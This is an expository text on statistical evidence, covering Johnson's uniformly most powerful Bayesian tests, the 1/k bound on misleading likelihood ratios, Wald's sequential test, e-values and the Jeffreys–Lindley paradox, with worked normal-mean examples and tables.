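| Mean under H1 | B exceeds 10 when x̄ is above | Probability if the mean is 1 | Probability if the mean is 0 | Average weight of evidence if the mean is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.923 | 0.005 | 34.7 decibans |
| 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.968 | 0.016 | 27.3 decibans |

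Johnson's alternative gives a Bayes factor above the threshold more often than the true alternative does, but only because its boundary is lower. For the same reason, it also does so more often when H0 is true. The Neyman–Pearson lemma compares tests of equal size, whereas Johnson compares Bayesian tests with equal thresholds, so "most powerful" means something different in each case. Johnson's prior also lowers the average weight of evidence, as any prior other than the true one must. Johnson proves this and accepts it as a drawback.

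The main use of these tests is to translate an ordinary test into a Bayes factor. A one-sided 5 per cent test of a normal mean has the same rejection region as Johnson's test with γ = 3.87, which is the highest likelihood ratio possible at the boundary of that region. Johnson argued that few researchers would regard odds of three or four to one as strong evidence for a new theory, and hoped that reporting both numbers would correct how they interpret "significant" results.

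Physicists announced the Higgs boson in 2012 based on a signal five standard errors above the background. The matching threshold is exp(12.5), or about 268,000. This is very strong evidence, but it is about a thirteenth of the odds of 3.5 million to one that a reader might infer from the probability of so large a fluctuation under H0. Johnson's article prints the threshold as 27,000, which is too low by a factor of ten.

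The translation works because Johnson's alternative changes with the sample size. For the 5 per cent test it is a mean of 0.82 with four measurements and 0.30 with thirty. Nobody's opinion about the mean depends on the sample size in this way, so B does not measure how the data should change the odds on a hypothesis anyone held beforehand. If H0 is true and γ is held at 4, the typical Bayes factor is ¼ however many measurements one takes, and B still favours H1 in a fifth of experiments.

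Johnson suggested raising the threshold exponentially with the sample size, for instance from 4 at 100 measurements to 16 at 200 and 64 at 300. The size of the test then falls from about 5 per cent to 1 and 0.2 per cent, while the alternative mean stays at 0.17. With a fixed alternative, evidence for a true H0 can accumulate, but the investigator must decide which mean is worth testing, which Johnson's method was meant to make unnecessary.

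## How often a large ratio misleads, and e-values

Johnson's tests use a fixed Bayes factor threshold, so their false-rejection rate depends on the problem. When H0 is simple, a property of the likelihood ratio puts an upper bound on that rate for any distributions and any number of measurements.

### The 1/k bound

Average the likelihood ratio over the possible outcomes, weighting each outcome by its probability under H0:

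Σ p₀(x) · p₁(x)/p₀(x) = Σ p₁(x) = 1.

So when H0 is true the ratio averages 1. (If H1 allows outcomes that are impossible under H0, the sum leaves them out and the average is below 1.) The ratio is never negative, so the outcomes whose ratio is at least k contribute at least k times their total probability to this average. Hence k · P₀(LR ≥ k) ≤ 1, or

P₀(LR ≥ k) ≤ 1/k.

A positive result in Royall's diagnostic test has a likelihood ratio of 47.5, so the false positive rate can be at most 1/47.5 = 0.021. The actual rate is 0.02. Five heads in a row favour a two-headed coin over a fair one by a factor of 32, and a fair coin gives five heads with probability exactly 1/32, so no smaller general bound is possible.

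With normal measurements the bound is loose. For ten measurements the ratio reaches 20 when x̄ is at least 0.80, which has probability 0.006 if the mean is 0, compared with the bound of 0.05, and probability 0.74 if the mean is 1. The bound is exact only if H1 puts all its probability on outcomes whose ratio is exactly k. Here, most samples that reach 20 under H1 go well beyond it.

The proof requires choosing H1 before seeing the data, so the bound does not apply when H1 is a trick deck picked to match the card just drawn.

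### Misleading and weak evidence

Royall used these probabilities to plan experiments. An experimenter who regards a ratio of 8 as fairly strong evidence may get a ratio of at least 8 for the true hypothesis, a ratio of at least 8 for the false one (which Royall called misleading evidence), or a ratio in between (which he called weak evidence). Royall wanted a sample large enough to make both misleading and weak evidence improbable. In the normal example, the probabilities are the same whichever hypothesis is true.

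| n | Strong evidence for the true hypothesis | Weak evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.938 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.484 | 0.495 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.822 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| 16 | 0.931 | 0.064 | 0.006 |
| 30 | 0.991 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Misleading evidence is rare with one measurement because strong evidence of any kind is rare. As measurements are added, its probability rises and then falls. If the two means are d standard errors apart, the probability is that of a standard normal variable exceeding d/2 + (ln k)/d. The probability is highest when d = √(2 ln k), and the alternative in Johnson's test is at the same distance. For a normal mean, the highest probability of misleading evidence is 0.021 for k = 8 and 0.004 for k = 32, compared with bounds of 0.125 and 0.031.

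*A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior* reports the same pattern for Bayes factors. When there is no true difference between two groups of ten people each, and the cut-offs are 10 and 1/10, the result is inconclusive more than 99 per cent of the time.

As the sample grows, the probabilities of weak and misleading evidence both fall to zero, while a test of fixed size keeps rejecting a true H0 at the same rate. Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues (2019), in *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification*, regard this as the main difference between the two approaches and find that it widens when neither hypothesis is true. Suppose the true mean in the normal example is 0.4, so both hypotheses are false but H0 is closer to the truth. The probability that the 5 per cent test rejects H0 is 0.71 for thirty measurements and 0.99 for a hundred. The probability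 that the likelihood ratio favours H1 by 8 or more is 0.18 for thirty measurements, 0.11 for a hundred and 0.0006 for a thousand.

The figure of 0.18 can exceed the bound of 1/8 because the bound assumes that H0 is exactly true. The 5 per cent test is also right to reject a mean of 0 here. The rejection is an error only if the aim is to find which of the two models is closer to the truth, which is how the ecologists Dennis and colleagues see model selection.

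### Checking after every measurement

Investigators often check their data as it arrives and stop when the result is convincing. This makes an ordinary test's error rate higher than its stated level. A two-sided 5 per cent test applied after each of the first ten measurements rejects a true H0 about 19 per cent of the time, and one applied after each of the first hundred does so about 37 per cent of the time. If testing continues indefinitely, the test is certain to reject even a true H0 eventually.

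The 1/k bound still holds in this case. Rohde's proof follows the statistician Herbert Robbins. Let Sₙ be the set of samples in which the ratio reaches k for the first time at measurement n.

1. Every sample in Sₙ is at least k times as probable under H1 as under H0, so P₀(Sₙ) ≤ P₁(Sₙ)/k.
2. The ratio can reach k for the first time only once, so the sets S₁, S₂, … do not overlap, and their probabilities under H1 add up to at most 1.
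3. Adding the inequalities for every n gives P₀(the ratio ever reaches k) ≤ 1/k.

Someone who keeps collecting data to obtain a ratio of 20 against a true H0 will therefore fail at least 95 times in 100, even with no limit on the number of measurements. In the normal example, the probability of ever reaching 20 is about 0.028, compared with 0.006 if the ratio is checked only once, after ten measurements. The probability is below the bound of 0.05 because a ratio that reaches 20 usually overshoots it.

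If H0 is simple, the result also covers a Bayes factor whose prior on the alternatives is fixed in advance, since averaging the likelihood over that prior turns H1 into a single distribution. It does not cover the generalised likelihood ratio, which uses a new best-fitting mean after each measurement. In the normal problem, that ratio will eventually pass any threshold, even if the mean is exactly 0.

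### Wald's sequential test

In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the investigator compares the likelihood ratio after every measurement with two limits, A above 1 and B below 1. They reject H0 if the ratio is at least A, accept H0 if it is at most B, and otherwise take another measurement.

The limits follow from the error rates one wants. All the samples that lead to rejection are at least A times as probable under H1 as under H0, so 1 − β ≥ Aα. All those that lead to acceptance are at most B times as probable under H1, so β ≤ B(1 − α). Wald treated both inequalities as equations, which gives

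A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

For error rates of 0.05, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Calculating them requires neither a prior nor the distribution of the ratio.

In the normal example the ratio overshoots these limits, so the actual error rates are each about 0.03, and the test takes about seven measurements on average. A test with a fixed sample size needs fifteen to match those error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error rates can have a smaller average sample size, whether H0 or H1 is true.

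The proof uses a Bayesian problem in which each measurement has a cost and each error a loss. After any number of measurements, the investigator's posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Whether another measurement is worth its cost depends only on these odds, because future measurements behave the same way however many have been taken. The best plan is to stop when the odds leave a fixed interval. The limits for the likelihood ratio are therefore also fixed, unlike the falling cut-off of a 5 per cent test. A plan with a smaller average sample size and no higher error rates would have a lower total expected cost, which would contradict the optimality of this plan.

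The saving is an average that assumes one of the two hypotheses is true. If the mean is 0.5, halfway between them, the test takes about thirteen measurements on average, and some runs go on much longer. Wald's test suits problems such as quality control, where each item inspected costs money. Statisticians have also applied a version of it, adjusted for patients' risks, to data on the English doctor Harold Shipman, and shown that it could have helped to identify him as a murderer well before the authorities did.

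### Power when the cut-off is a fixed ratio

The rule "reject H0 when the ratio exceeds 20" is a likelihood-ratio test, so the lemma applies and no other test of the same size has more power. But its size is not chosen in advance and depends on the distributions of the data under the two hypotheses. The table gives the normal example for cut-offs of 20 and 148.

| n | Size, cut-off 20 | Power, cut-off 20 | Size, cut-off 148 | Power, cut-off 148 |
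|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.006 | 0.00000002 | 0.000003 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.31 | 0.0002 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.74 | 0.0008 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.003 | 0.89 | 0.0006 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.0005 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.97 |

Astronomers commonly treat odds of 148 (e⁵) as decisive. In *The power of Bayesian evidence in astronomy*, Jenkins and Peacock (2011) analysed this example to find out how Bayes factors vary when an experiment is repeated. With one measurement, a result must be 5.5 standard deviations from 0 to give odds of 148, so an investigator who demands such odds will almost never reject H0, whether or not it is true.

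Their second example gives the mean a normal prior under H1. When the prior variance is eight times the variance of the sample mean, the threshold of 148 rejects a true H0 in about one of 5,000 experiments and a false H0 in about one of five. Jenkins and Peacock concluded that the stated odds have no obvious relationship to the error rate or the power, and that the amount of noise in the data matters far more than either the odds or the threshold.

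They also stressed that the Bayes factor varies widely from one experiment to the next. In the normal example with ten measurements and a true mean of 1, the logarithm of the ratio is normal with mean 5 and standard deviation √10. The median ratio is 148, but about a sixth of experiments give less than 6.3 and another sixth give more than 3,500. They saw little point in computing a Bayes factor to better than a factor of two, though astronomers put great effort into the integrals.

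In simulations of spectral lines, the odds also depended heavily on which models were compared. The task was to distinguish the true line shape, a Lorentzian, from one other. Adding a curved background to the Lorentzian model, which the simulated data did not have, cut the odds in its favour by five orders of magnitude. Reasonable priors on the two extra parameters recovered three of those five orders.

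The finding should not surprise a Bayesian, because posterior odds concern the hypotheses given the data, while error rates concern the data given a hypothesis. The odds do have a long-run meaning if H0 and H1 are true equally often: among all the experiments whose ratio exceeds 148, H1 is true in more than 148 of every 149. This can hold even when the rule misses nearly every true H1. A ratio below 148 does not amount to accepting H0, although Jenkins and Peacock's two-way decision rule assumes it does. Most such ratios are weak evidence in Royall's sense. Jenkins and Peacock are still right to warn that a threshold fixed without regard to the sample size can make an experiment pointless, and the investigator can find this out before running it.

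### Planning the sample size

In 2024, Pawel and Leonhard Held derived formulas for this calculation that make simulation unnecessary in many ordinary problems. *Using the bfpwr package* (Pawel, 2024) applies them to a difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations. Under H1 the difference has a normal prior with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1, and the investigator wants a Bayes factor of at least 10.

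| Aim | People per group |
|---|---|
| 85 per cent chance of a factor of 10 for H1, if H1 is true | 500 |
| 90 per cent chance of a factor of 10 for H1, if H1 is true | 1,293 |
| 90 per cent chance of a factor of 10 for H0, if H0 is true | 2,729 |

Going from 85 to 90 per cent takes so many more people because "if H1 is true" here means that the difference is drawn at random from the prior. One draw in ten lies within 0.13 of zero, and only a very large study can distinguish differences that small from zero.

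Pawel therefore separates two priors. The analysis prior goes into the Bayes factor, and the design prior describes the differences the planner expects. If the planner keeps the analysis prior but assumes a difference of exactly 0.3, about 440 people per group give a 90 per cent chance of a Bayes factor of 10. Setting the design prior to no difference gives the probability of misleading evidence for H1.

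Strong evidence for H0 requires a larger sample than strong evidence against it. When H0 is true, the Bayes factor in its favour grows only with the square root of the sample size, because H1 includes differences near zero that predict the data almost as well as H0 does. When the difference is a fixed nonzero value, the Bayes factor against H0 grows exponentially with the sample size.

### Betting against a hypothesis

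An e-value is the observed value of a non-negative statistic S, chosen before seeing the data, whose average under H0 is at most 1. The proof of the 1/k bound used only non-negativity and the limit on the average, so every such statistic satisfies P₀(S ≥ k) ≤ 1/k.

S is like the payoff of a ticket that costs $1. If H0 is true, the ticket pays at most $1 on average. A gambler who turns $1 into $50 has either been very lucky or shown that H0 is probably wrong.

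The experiment with five outcomes used to explain the lemma gives two such tickets.

| Outcome | Probability under H0 | Probability under H1 | Ticket paying the LR | All-or-nothing ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | $1 | $0 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.12 | $4 | $0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.40 | $8 | $20 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.36 | $0.90 | $0 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.10 | $0.20 | $0 |

Both tickets pay $1 on average if H0 is true. The all-or-nothing ticket corresponds to the most powerful test of size 0.05. It pays $1/0.05 = $20 when the test rejects H0 and nothing otherwise. If H1 is true, the all-or-nothing ticket pays $8 on average and the other pays $4.04.

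The lemma explains why the test does so well. If a ticket never pays more than 1/α, multiplying its payoff by α gives a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as the rejection probability of a randomised test. The size of that test is α times the ticket's average payoff under H0, so it is at most α, and its power is α times the average payoff under H1. The most powerful test of size α therefore corresponds to the ticket with the highest average payoff under H1 among those that pay at most 1/α.

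A high average payoff is a poor goal for a gambler who reinvests the winnings. Suppose H1 is true and the gambler bets everything in each of ten independent rounds. With the all-or-nothing tickets, the gambler ends with nothing unless C occurs in every round, which has a probability of about 1 in 9,500. The tickets that pay the likelihood ratio multiply the money by about 2.2 in a typical round, so ten rounds typically turn $1 into about $3,000.

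Because money multiplies from round to round, its logarithm adds up, and long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the payoff. The likelihood ratio has the highest possible average logarithm under H1. To prove this, let S be any other ticket and compare the two payoffs. Since ln y ≤ y − 1 for every positive y,

E₁[ln(S/LR)] ≤ E₁[S/LR] − 1.

Dividing by the likelihood ratio turns probabilities under H1 into probabilities under H0, so E₁[S/LR] is at most E₀[S], which is at most 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most zero, and no ticket grows faster on average under H1 than the likelihood ratio.

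Unlike the lemma, this result determines the ratio's value as well as how it ranks the outcomes. Doubling the payoff would break the condition on the average, and squaring it would either slow its growth or break the condition too. In the normal example, a bettor who expects a mean of m when the true mean is 1 gains m − m²/2 in log capital per measurement on average. This gain is 0.5 for m = 1, 0.375 for m = 0.5 and zero for m = 2, so a bettor who expects a mean of 2 gains nothing in the long run even though H0 is false.

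### What the bettor gives up and gains

Choosing an e-value for its growth reduces power when a single decision is made after a fixed number of measurements. With ten normal measurements and a permitted false-rejection rate of 0.05, the most powerful test has a power of 0.935, while a test that rejects only when the ratio is at least 20 has a power of 0.74.

In return, the bettor may decide as the work proceeds whether to continue. Chugg and colleagues describe a trial with 50 patients that gives a p-value of 0.1, meaning that a result at least as extreme would have probability 0.1 if H0 were true. The researchers' boss calls this promising and pays for 30 more patients. The standard ways of combining the two p-values are then invalid, because they assume that the second batch would have followed whatever the first had shown. If the researchers had used e-values, they could multiply them,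 so 4 from the first batch and 6 from the second would give 24. Under H0, whatever the first result, the second ticket still pays at most its price on average, so no plan for stopping or continuing can make the game favourable.

In a variation on the story, the boss hears only that the result is promising and orders the second batch, then cancels the order after learning that the p-value is 0.1. This p-value is still invalid, even though the data are exactly those of the original plan, because the trial would have continued with different data. An e-value of 4 would not be affected by the order or its cancellation.

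E-values also let the investigator choose the significance level after seeing the data. Suppose the investigator chooses a level α afterwards and rejects H0 only if S is at least 1/α. Suppose also that a false rejection at level α does harm of size 1/α, because people rely more on a rejection at a smaller level. The harm is then never greater than S, so its average under H0 is at most 1. If the investigator instead uses an ordinary p-value and always rejects at the smallest level it allows, which is p itself, the harm is 1/p, and its average is infinite when p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

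Separate e-values for each sample size do not automatically form a sequence that is safe under stopping, because an investigator could stop at whichever one happened to be largest. The running product of the payoffs from tickets bought one after another is safe. A small e-value need not favour H0, since a ticket that pays $1 whatever the data also satisfies the definition. A small likelihood ratio does favour H0 over H1, because its reciprocal is a fair bet against H1.

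### Unknown parameters under H0

If H0 is composite, an e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 at every parameter value that H0 allows. A Bayes factor generally averages 1 only over the prior on H0, so the 1/k bound holds only on average over that prior.

Suppose a medical test is positive for 90 per cent of people with a disease, 1 per cent of healthy people, and 19 per cent of people with a harmless condition that resembles the disease. H0 is that the patient does not have the disease, with equal prior weight on being healthy and on having the harmless condition. A positive result then has probability 0.10 under H0, and the Bayes factor is 0.90/0.10 = 9. Averaged over H0, the probability of a Bayes factor of at least 9 is at most 1/9, or about 0.111. The average probability of a positive result, 0.10, is below this bound, but the probability for people with the harmless condition,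 0.19, is above it.

If all the prior weight under H0 is on the harmless condition, a positive result gives a Bayes factor of 0.90/0.19 = 4.7 and a negative one gives 0.10/0.81 = 0.12. This factor averages 1 for people with the harmless condition and 0.17 for healthy people, so it is an e-value for the whole of H0.

Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen showed in 2024 that the same method works for a wide range of parametric hypotheses. For any prior w on H0, let m_w be the marginal likelihood, and choose the w that makes the average of ln(p₁/m_w) under H1 as small as possible. This is the version of H0 that is hardest to tell apart from H1. To see why it works, move a small fraction ε of the prior weight to some parameter value θ. The average changes at an initial rate of

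1 − E_θ[p₁/m_w]

per unit of ε. Since w already gives the minimum, this rate cannot be negative, so the Bayes factor p₁/m_w averages at most 1 at θ. The same holds for every other θ that H0 allows. The argument about ln y then shows that no other e-value for H0 grows faster under H1.

Martin Larsson, Aaditya Ramdas and Johannes Ruf extended the theory in 2025 and called the optimal e-value the numeraire. If H0 and H1 are both composite, the analyst may choose any prior on H1. Chugg and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, exactly one prior on H0 then makes the Bayes factor an e-value.

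That prior need not match anyone's beliefs. A physician who thinks that healthy people and people with the harmless condition are equally common among patients without the disease should multiply the prior odds by 9 after a positive result, not by 4.7. The second figure is lower because its guarantee has to hold for both groups.

The usual prior for the t-test, which tests whether a normal mean is 0 when the standard deviation σ is unknown, already provides the guarantee. The Bayes factor uses a prior density proportional to 1/σ under both hypotheses and an ordinary prior on the ratio of the mean to σ under H1. The density 1/σ has an infinite total, so it is not a probability distribution, but the factor still averages exactly 1 under H0 for every σ. This is because the factor depends on the data only through quantities that do not change with the unit of measurement, such as the ratio of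 one measurement to another. These quantities have the same distribution under H0 whatever σ is, so H0 is in effect simple. The guarantee also holds when sampling stops early, as long as the decision to stop depends only on these quantities.

Universal inference is a cruder method that needs no prior on H0. Before each measurement, the analyst uses the earlier data to choose a density from H1. The analyst then multiplies together the densities these choices assign to the observed values and divides the product by the maximum likelihood under H0. That maximum is at least as large as the likelihood at the true parameter value, so the quotient cannot exceed a ratio whose average is 1. When H1 is simple, the numeraire is never smaller than this quotient and is sometimes larger. But universal inference remains valid under optional stopping, and the numeraire generally does not.

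### Twenty-one criteria

Chugg and colleagues collected 21 criteria for a measure of evidence from the Bayesian, likelihood and error-probability traditions, and judged p-values, likelihood ratios, Bayes factors and e-values against each. The table gives their verdicts on the criteria that separate the measures most. The Bayes factor column is for a Bayes factor whose prior the analyst chooses freely, and the e-value column covers only what holds for all e-values.

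| Criterion | p-value | LR, simple hypotheses | Bayes factor | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not depend on the analyst | partly | yes | no | partly |
| Favours the true hypothesis as data accumulate | no | yes | yes | no |
| Same meaning at every sample size | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Can count against a hypothesis without a rival | yes | no | no | yes |
| Bounds the rate of false rejection | yes | yes | no | yes |
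| Handles composite hypotheses | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Obeys the strict likelihood principle | no | yes | yes | no |
| Combines results whose dependence is unknown | yes | no | no | yes |
| Combines studies when one result prompts the next | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Unaffected by stopping a study early | no | yes | yes | no |

The "no" for early stopping applies to an e-value designed for a whole batch of data, but a running product of bets allows early stopping. The answer for combining results is "yes" because the average of several e-values is also an e-value, no matter how the studies depend on one another.

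Chugg and colleagues conclude that e-values satisfy the most criteria among the measures that can handle composite hypotheses. A plain count does not support this, since all e-values fully meet 12 of the 21 criteria and the Bayes factor meets 14. The conclusion holds only if one discounts the six criteria about continuing, stopping and combining studies, where the Bayes factor keeps its meaning but in general provides no error rates. They warn that the list is not a scorecard, because the criteria do not have equal weight and each tradition rejects some of the others' demands. The Bayes factor's "no" for false rejections may not matter to someone who wants to update odds, but it may matter most to someone who has to defend a decision to people with different priors.

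They concede several weaknesses. Converting a p-value into an e-value usually gives a weak one, so the analyst has to design a good e-value for each problem. The numeraire can be incoherent, meaning it can give more evidence against a broad hypothesis than against a narrower one within it. It is also unclear whether e-values for composite hypotheses can ignore events like the failure of Pratt's second voltmeter, as the likelihood ratio does.

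The weakness that Chugg and colleagues discuss at most length is that one problem has many e-values. Suppose ten normal measurements have a mean of 0.8. A bettor who expected a mean of 1 now has $20, one who expected 0.5 has $16, and one who expected 2 has 2 cents. All three bets against H0 were fair, and all three bettors saw the same data. Chugg and colleagues reply that p-values and Bayes factors also depend on the analyst's choices. They admit, though, that e-value researchers agree less about aiming for growth than followers of Neyman and Pearson do about aiming for power, and that growth has several incompatible definitions when H1 is composite.

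## How the prior on parameters can reverse a Bayes factor

Bayes factors for composite hypotheses depend on the prior on the parameters. The same measurements can favour H1 under one prior and H0 under another.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Suppose again that n measurements have standard deviation 1, that their mean is 0 under H0, and that under H1 the mean has a normal prior centred on 0 with standard deviation τ. With z = √n x̄, the Bayes factor for H1 over H0 is, as before,

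B = (1 + nτ²)^(−1/2) · exp[(z²/2) · nτ²/(1 + nτ²)].

Let τ = 1 and fix z at 1.96, where a two-sided 5 per cent test barely rejects H0. The last column assumes even prior odds.

| n | Sample mean | B | Probability of H0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.620 | 1.73 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 16,818 | 0.015 | 0.053 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

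The test rejects H0 in every row, while the Bayes factor in favour of H0 grows without limit as the number of measurements increases. The row for 16,818 measurements comes from *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013), which uses it to illustrate the conflict Lindley described in 1957. With that many measurements, a frequentist can be 95 per cent confident that the mean is not 0 while a Bayesian is 95 per cent sure that it is. If H0 starts out ten times as probable as H1, 164 measurements are enough to produce the same conflict. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that Jeffreys had mentioned the effect in 1939, which is why it carries both names.

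This happens because the marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over the prior. With 16,818 measurements, only means between 0 and 0.030 fit the sample better than a mean of 0 does. Under H1, that range has a prior probability of 0.012, and the rest of the prior is on means that fit worse, most of them much worse. With ten measurements, the corresponding range is 0 to 1.24, which has a prior probability of 0.39.

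The likelihood of the best-fitting mean is 6.8 times that of 0 in every row, so a ratio based on the maximised likelihood always agrees with the test. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the difference between this ratio and B to the "Ockham factor", which is roughly the standard error divided by the width of the prior. This factor penalises H1 for spreading its predictions widely. B favours H0 only if the factor is smaller than the reciprocal of the maximised ratio. For a result five standard errors from 0, the physicists' criterion for a discovery, the prior would have to be about 268,000 times as wide as the standard error. Giving H0 less prior probability does not remove the penalty, because B does not depend on the prior odds.

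### Which side is right

A Bayesian who keeps collecting data will not end up believing H0 if it is false, though the table may suggest otherwise. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) explains that z cannot stay at 1.96 if H0 is false, because it grows with √n. Suppose the true mean is 0.1 and the sample mean is close to it. With τ = 1, a hundred measurements favour H0 by 6 to 1, a thousand favour H1 by 4.7 to 1, and two thousand favour H1 by 490 to 1. If H0 is true, z keeps varying around 0 and B tends to 0. Robert makes the same point and adds that commentators often overlook it.

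This answer shows that the Bayes factor favors the true hypothesis as the sample grows, but not what to conclude from a single sample of 16,818 measurements with a mean of 0.015.

Part of the conflict comes from keeping the size at 5 per cent. As Robert observes, Neyman and Pearson's approach suggests lowering both error rates as the sample grows. Suppose an investigator uses the prior only to weight the average of the power. With 16,818 measurements, the test that rejects H0 when B exceeds 1 has its boundary at z = 3.12 and a size of 0.002. Moving the boundary to 1.96 raises average power by 0.007 and the rate of false rejection by 0.048. A frequentist who weighs the two errors equally would therefore prefer the boundary at 3.12, as the Bayesian does.

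The philosopher and econometrician Aris Spanos defended the frequentist side in a 2013 paper that Robert discusses. Spanos held that a rejection in a large sample shows only a small departure from H0, and that a severity assessment shows how small. For the 16,818 measurements, the severity is 0.975 for the claim that the mean is above 0, 0.75 for above 0.01, and 0.26 for above 0.02. Spanos also objected that the Bayes factor treats a failure to find evidence against H0 as evidence for it. Robert replied that severity also depends on an outside judgement about which departures from H0 are large enough to matter.

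Both sides agree that the mean is between about 0 and 0.03, but they disagree about whether it is exactly 0. The answer depends on whether 0 deserved a substantial prior probability. Lindley insisted that the value stated by H0 is different in kind from every other value, however close. That is reasonable for a test of extrasensory perception, where most scientists expect a true effect of exactly zero. Robert cites such a test in which the p-value was below 0.01 and the Bayes factor favoured H0 by 12 to 1.

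Few people think that two drugs have exactly equal effects, so "the mean is 0" is a convenient approximation of "the mean is too small to matter". This does little harm when the standard error is much larger than the effects one would ignore, but with 16,818 measurements the standard error is 0.008. A Bayesian who spreads the whole prior smoothly, with no special weight on 0, would conclude from this sample that the mean is above 0 with probability 0.975, equal to the severity.

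Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (2023), in *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength*, try to accommodate both verdicts. They measure evidence for a parameter value by its relative belief ratio, its posterior probability or density divided by its prior one. For a mean of 0 in this sample the ratio is 19, so there is evidence for H0. They measure the strength of that evidence by the posterior probability that the true value has a ratio no higher than this one. Here that probability is about 0.05, so the evidence favours H0 but is very weak. The figure matches the two-sided p-value because the calculation uses a smooth prior without special weight on 0. Someone who gives H0 a prior probability of one half gets a posterior probability of 0.95 for it, and so has no reason to use the 0.05 as a measure of how far to trust H0.

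### The scale at which the factor changes sides

B depends on the sample size and the prior variance only through their product, k = nτ². Widening the prior therefore has the same effect on B as adding measurements with z fixed, so two people whose priors differ in width can disagree about which hypothesis the same ordinary-sized sample favours. Lovric worked out exactly when this happens.

The slope of ln B with respect to k is

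(z² − 1 − k) / (2(1 + k)²).

When k = 0, the prior under H1 puts all its weight on 0, so the hypotheses agree and B = 1. If |z| is at most 1, the slope is negative for every k above 0, and B favours H0 under every such prior. If |z| is above 1, B rises until k = z² − 1 and then falls towards 0. It must pass 1 on the way down, and it does so only once, at the value of k for which

(1 + k) ln(1 + k) = z²k.

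For z = 2 (p = 0.046), the Bayes factor crosses 1 at k = 49.4, or τ = 0.99 with fifty measurements. Lovric gives the Bayes factors as H0 over H1, 0.83 for τ = 0.8 and 1.47 for τ = 1.5. As H1 over H0, they are 1.21 and 0.68.

| τ, with n = 50 | B if z = 2 | B if z = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.7 |
| 0.245 | 2.24 | 14.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.21 | 13.7 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 11.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 2.5 |

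Statisticians have known since the 1950s that a wide prior favours H0. Lindley remarked in 1957 that the prior was the only assumption in the argument that anyone would question. Lovric adds an equation for the crossing point, so an investigator can check whether that point falls among the priors that colleagues might reasonably hold.

With fifty measurements, at least, the reversal is less dramatic than it sounds, because the data on which reasonable people reach opposite verdicts are weak. Bayes factors of 1.21 and 0.68 are both at most barely worth mentioning on Jeffreys's scale, and with z = 2 no normal prior centred on 0 gives H1 a factor above 2.24. With z = 3, the Bayes factor favours H0 only if τ exceeds 12.7, and hardly anyone would expect a mean twelve standard deviations from 0.

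The disagreement is more serious in large samples. Lovric's example is a clinical trial with 5,000 measurements and z = 1.96, where the Bayes factor switches from favouring H1 to favouring H0 at τ = 0.09. A prior with τ = 0.05 gives a factor of 1.6 for H1, τ = 0.707 gives 7.3 for H0, and τ = 2 gives 20.7 for H0. Lovric calls the narrowest prior unusually sceptical. But a trial that enrols thousands of people is often designed to detect a small effect, so a narrow prior may be the sensible one.

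Berger and Sellke (1987) considered priors that give the two hypotheses equal probability and whose density under the alternative is symmetric about 0 and never rises as the mean moves away from 0. With any such prior, whatever its width, a p-value of 0.05 for a normal mean leaves H0 with a posterior probability of at least 0.30. The choice among these priors can make such a result evidence for H0, but cannot make it strong evidence against H0.

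### Choosing the prior

One reply to Lovric is that the two analysts were testing different hypotheses. Johnson characterises hypotheses by the priors they place on the parameters, so a normal prior on the mean with standard deviation 0.8 and one with standard deviation 1.5 are rival hypotheses with different predictions. Robert similarly argues that if someone can say nothing about the mean under H1, the data cannot favour H1 over a definite value. This reply removes the logical contradiction, but a scientist who asks whether a treatment has an effect does not usually have either distribution in mind, and the answer now depends on which one the analyst supplies.

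The natural remedy is to base the prior on knowledge of the subject. If similar treatments have shifted the measurement by about 0.3 standard deviations, τ = 0.3 is a reasonable choice, and the sample with z = 2 and n = 50 gives a Bayes factor of 2.2 in favor of H1. This works well where such a record exists. Johnson doubts that it can become general practice, because scientists' opinions about the size of an effect usually vary too much for one scientist's Bayes factor to interest the others.

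An investigator can also report how the factor varies with the prior. Kass and Raftery considered such checks important and feasible, and *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) addresses how to do them with little computation. For z = 2 and n = 50, the factor stays between 0.68 and 2.24 for every τ from 0.1 to 1.5, so the data hardly distinguish the hypotheses. For the trial with 5,000 measurements, the factor runs from 1.6 in favor of H1 to 20.7 in favor of H0. Readers can see from this range that the prior matters, but they still have to choose a prior. Johnson adds that journals have been unwilling to print a range of factors in place of a single p-value.

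A default prior gives a single Bayes factor, but the prior is chosen by convention. A common default for t-tests is a Cauchy distribution with scale 0.707, and Lovric found that it gives a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1 for z = 2 and n = 50. Scales of 0.6 and 1 give about 1.1 and 0.8, so the choice of scale here determines which hypothesis the data favour.

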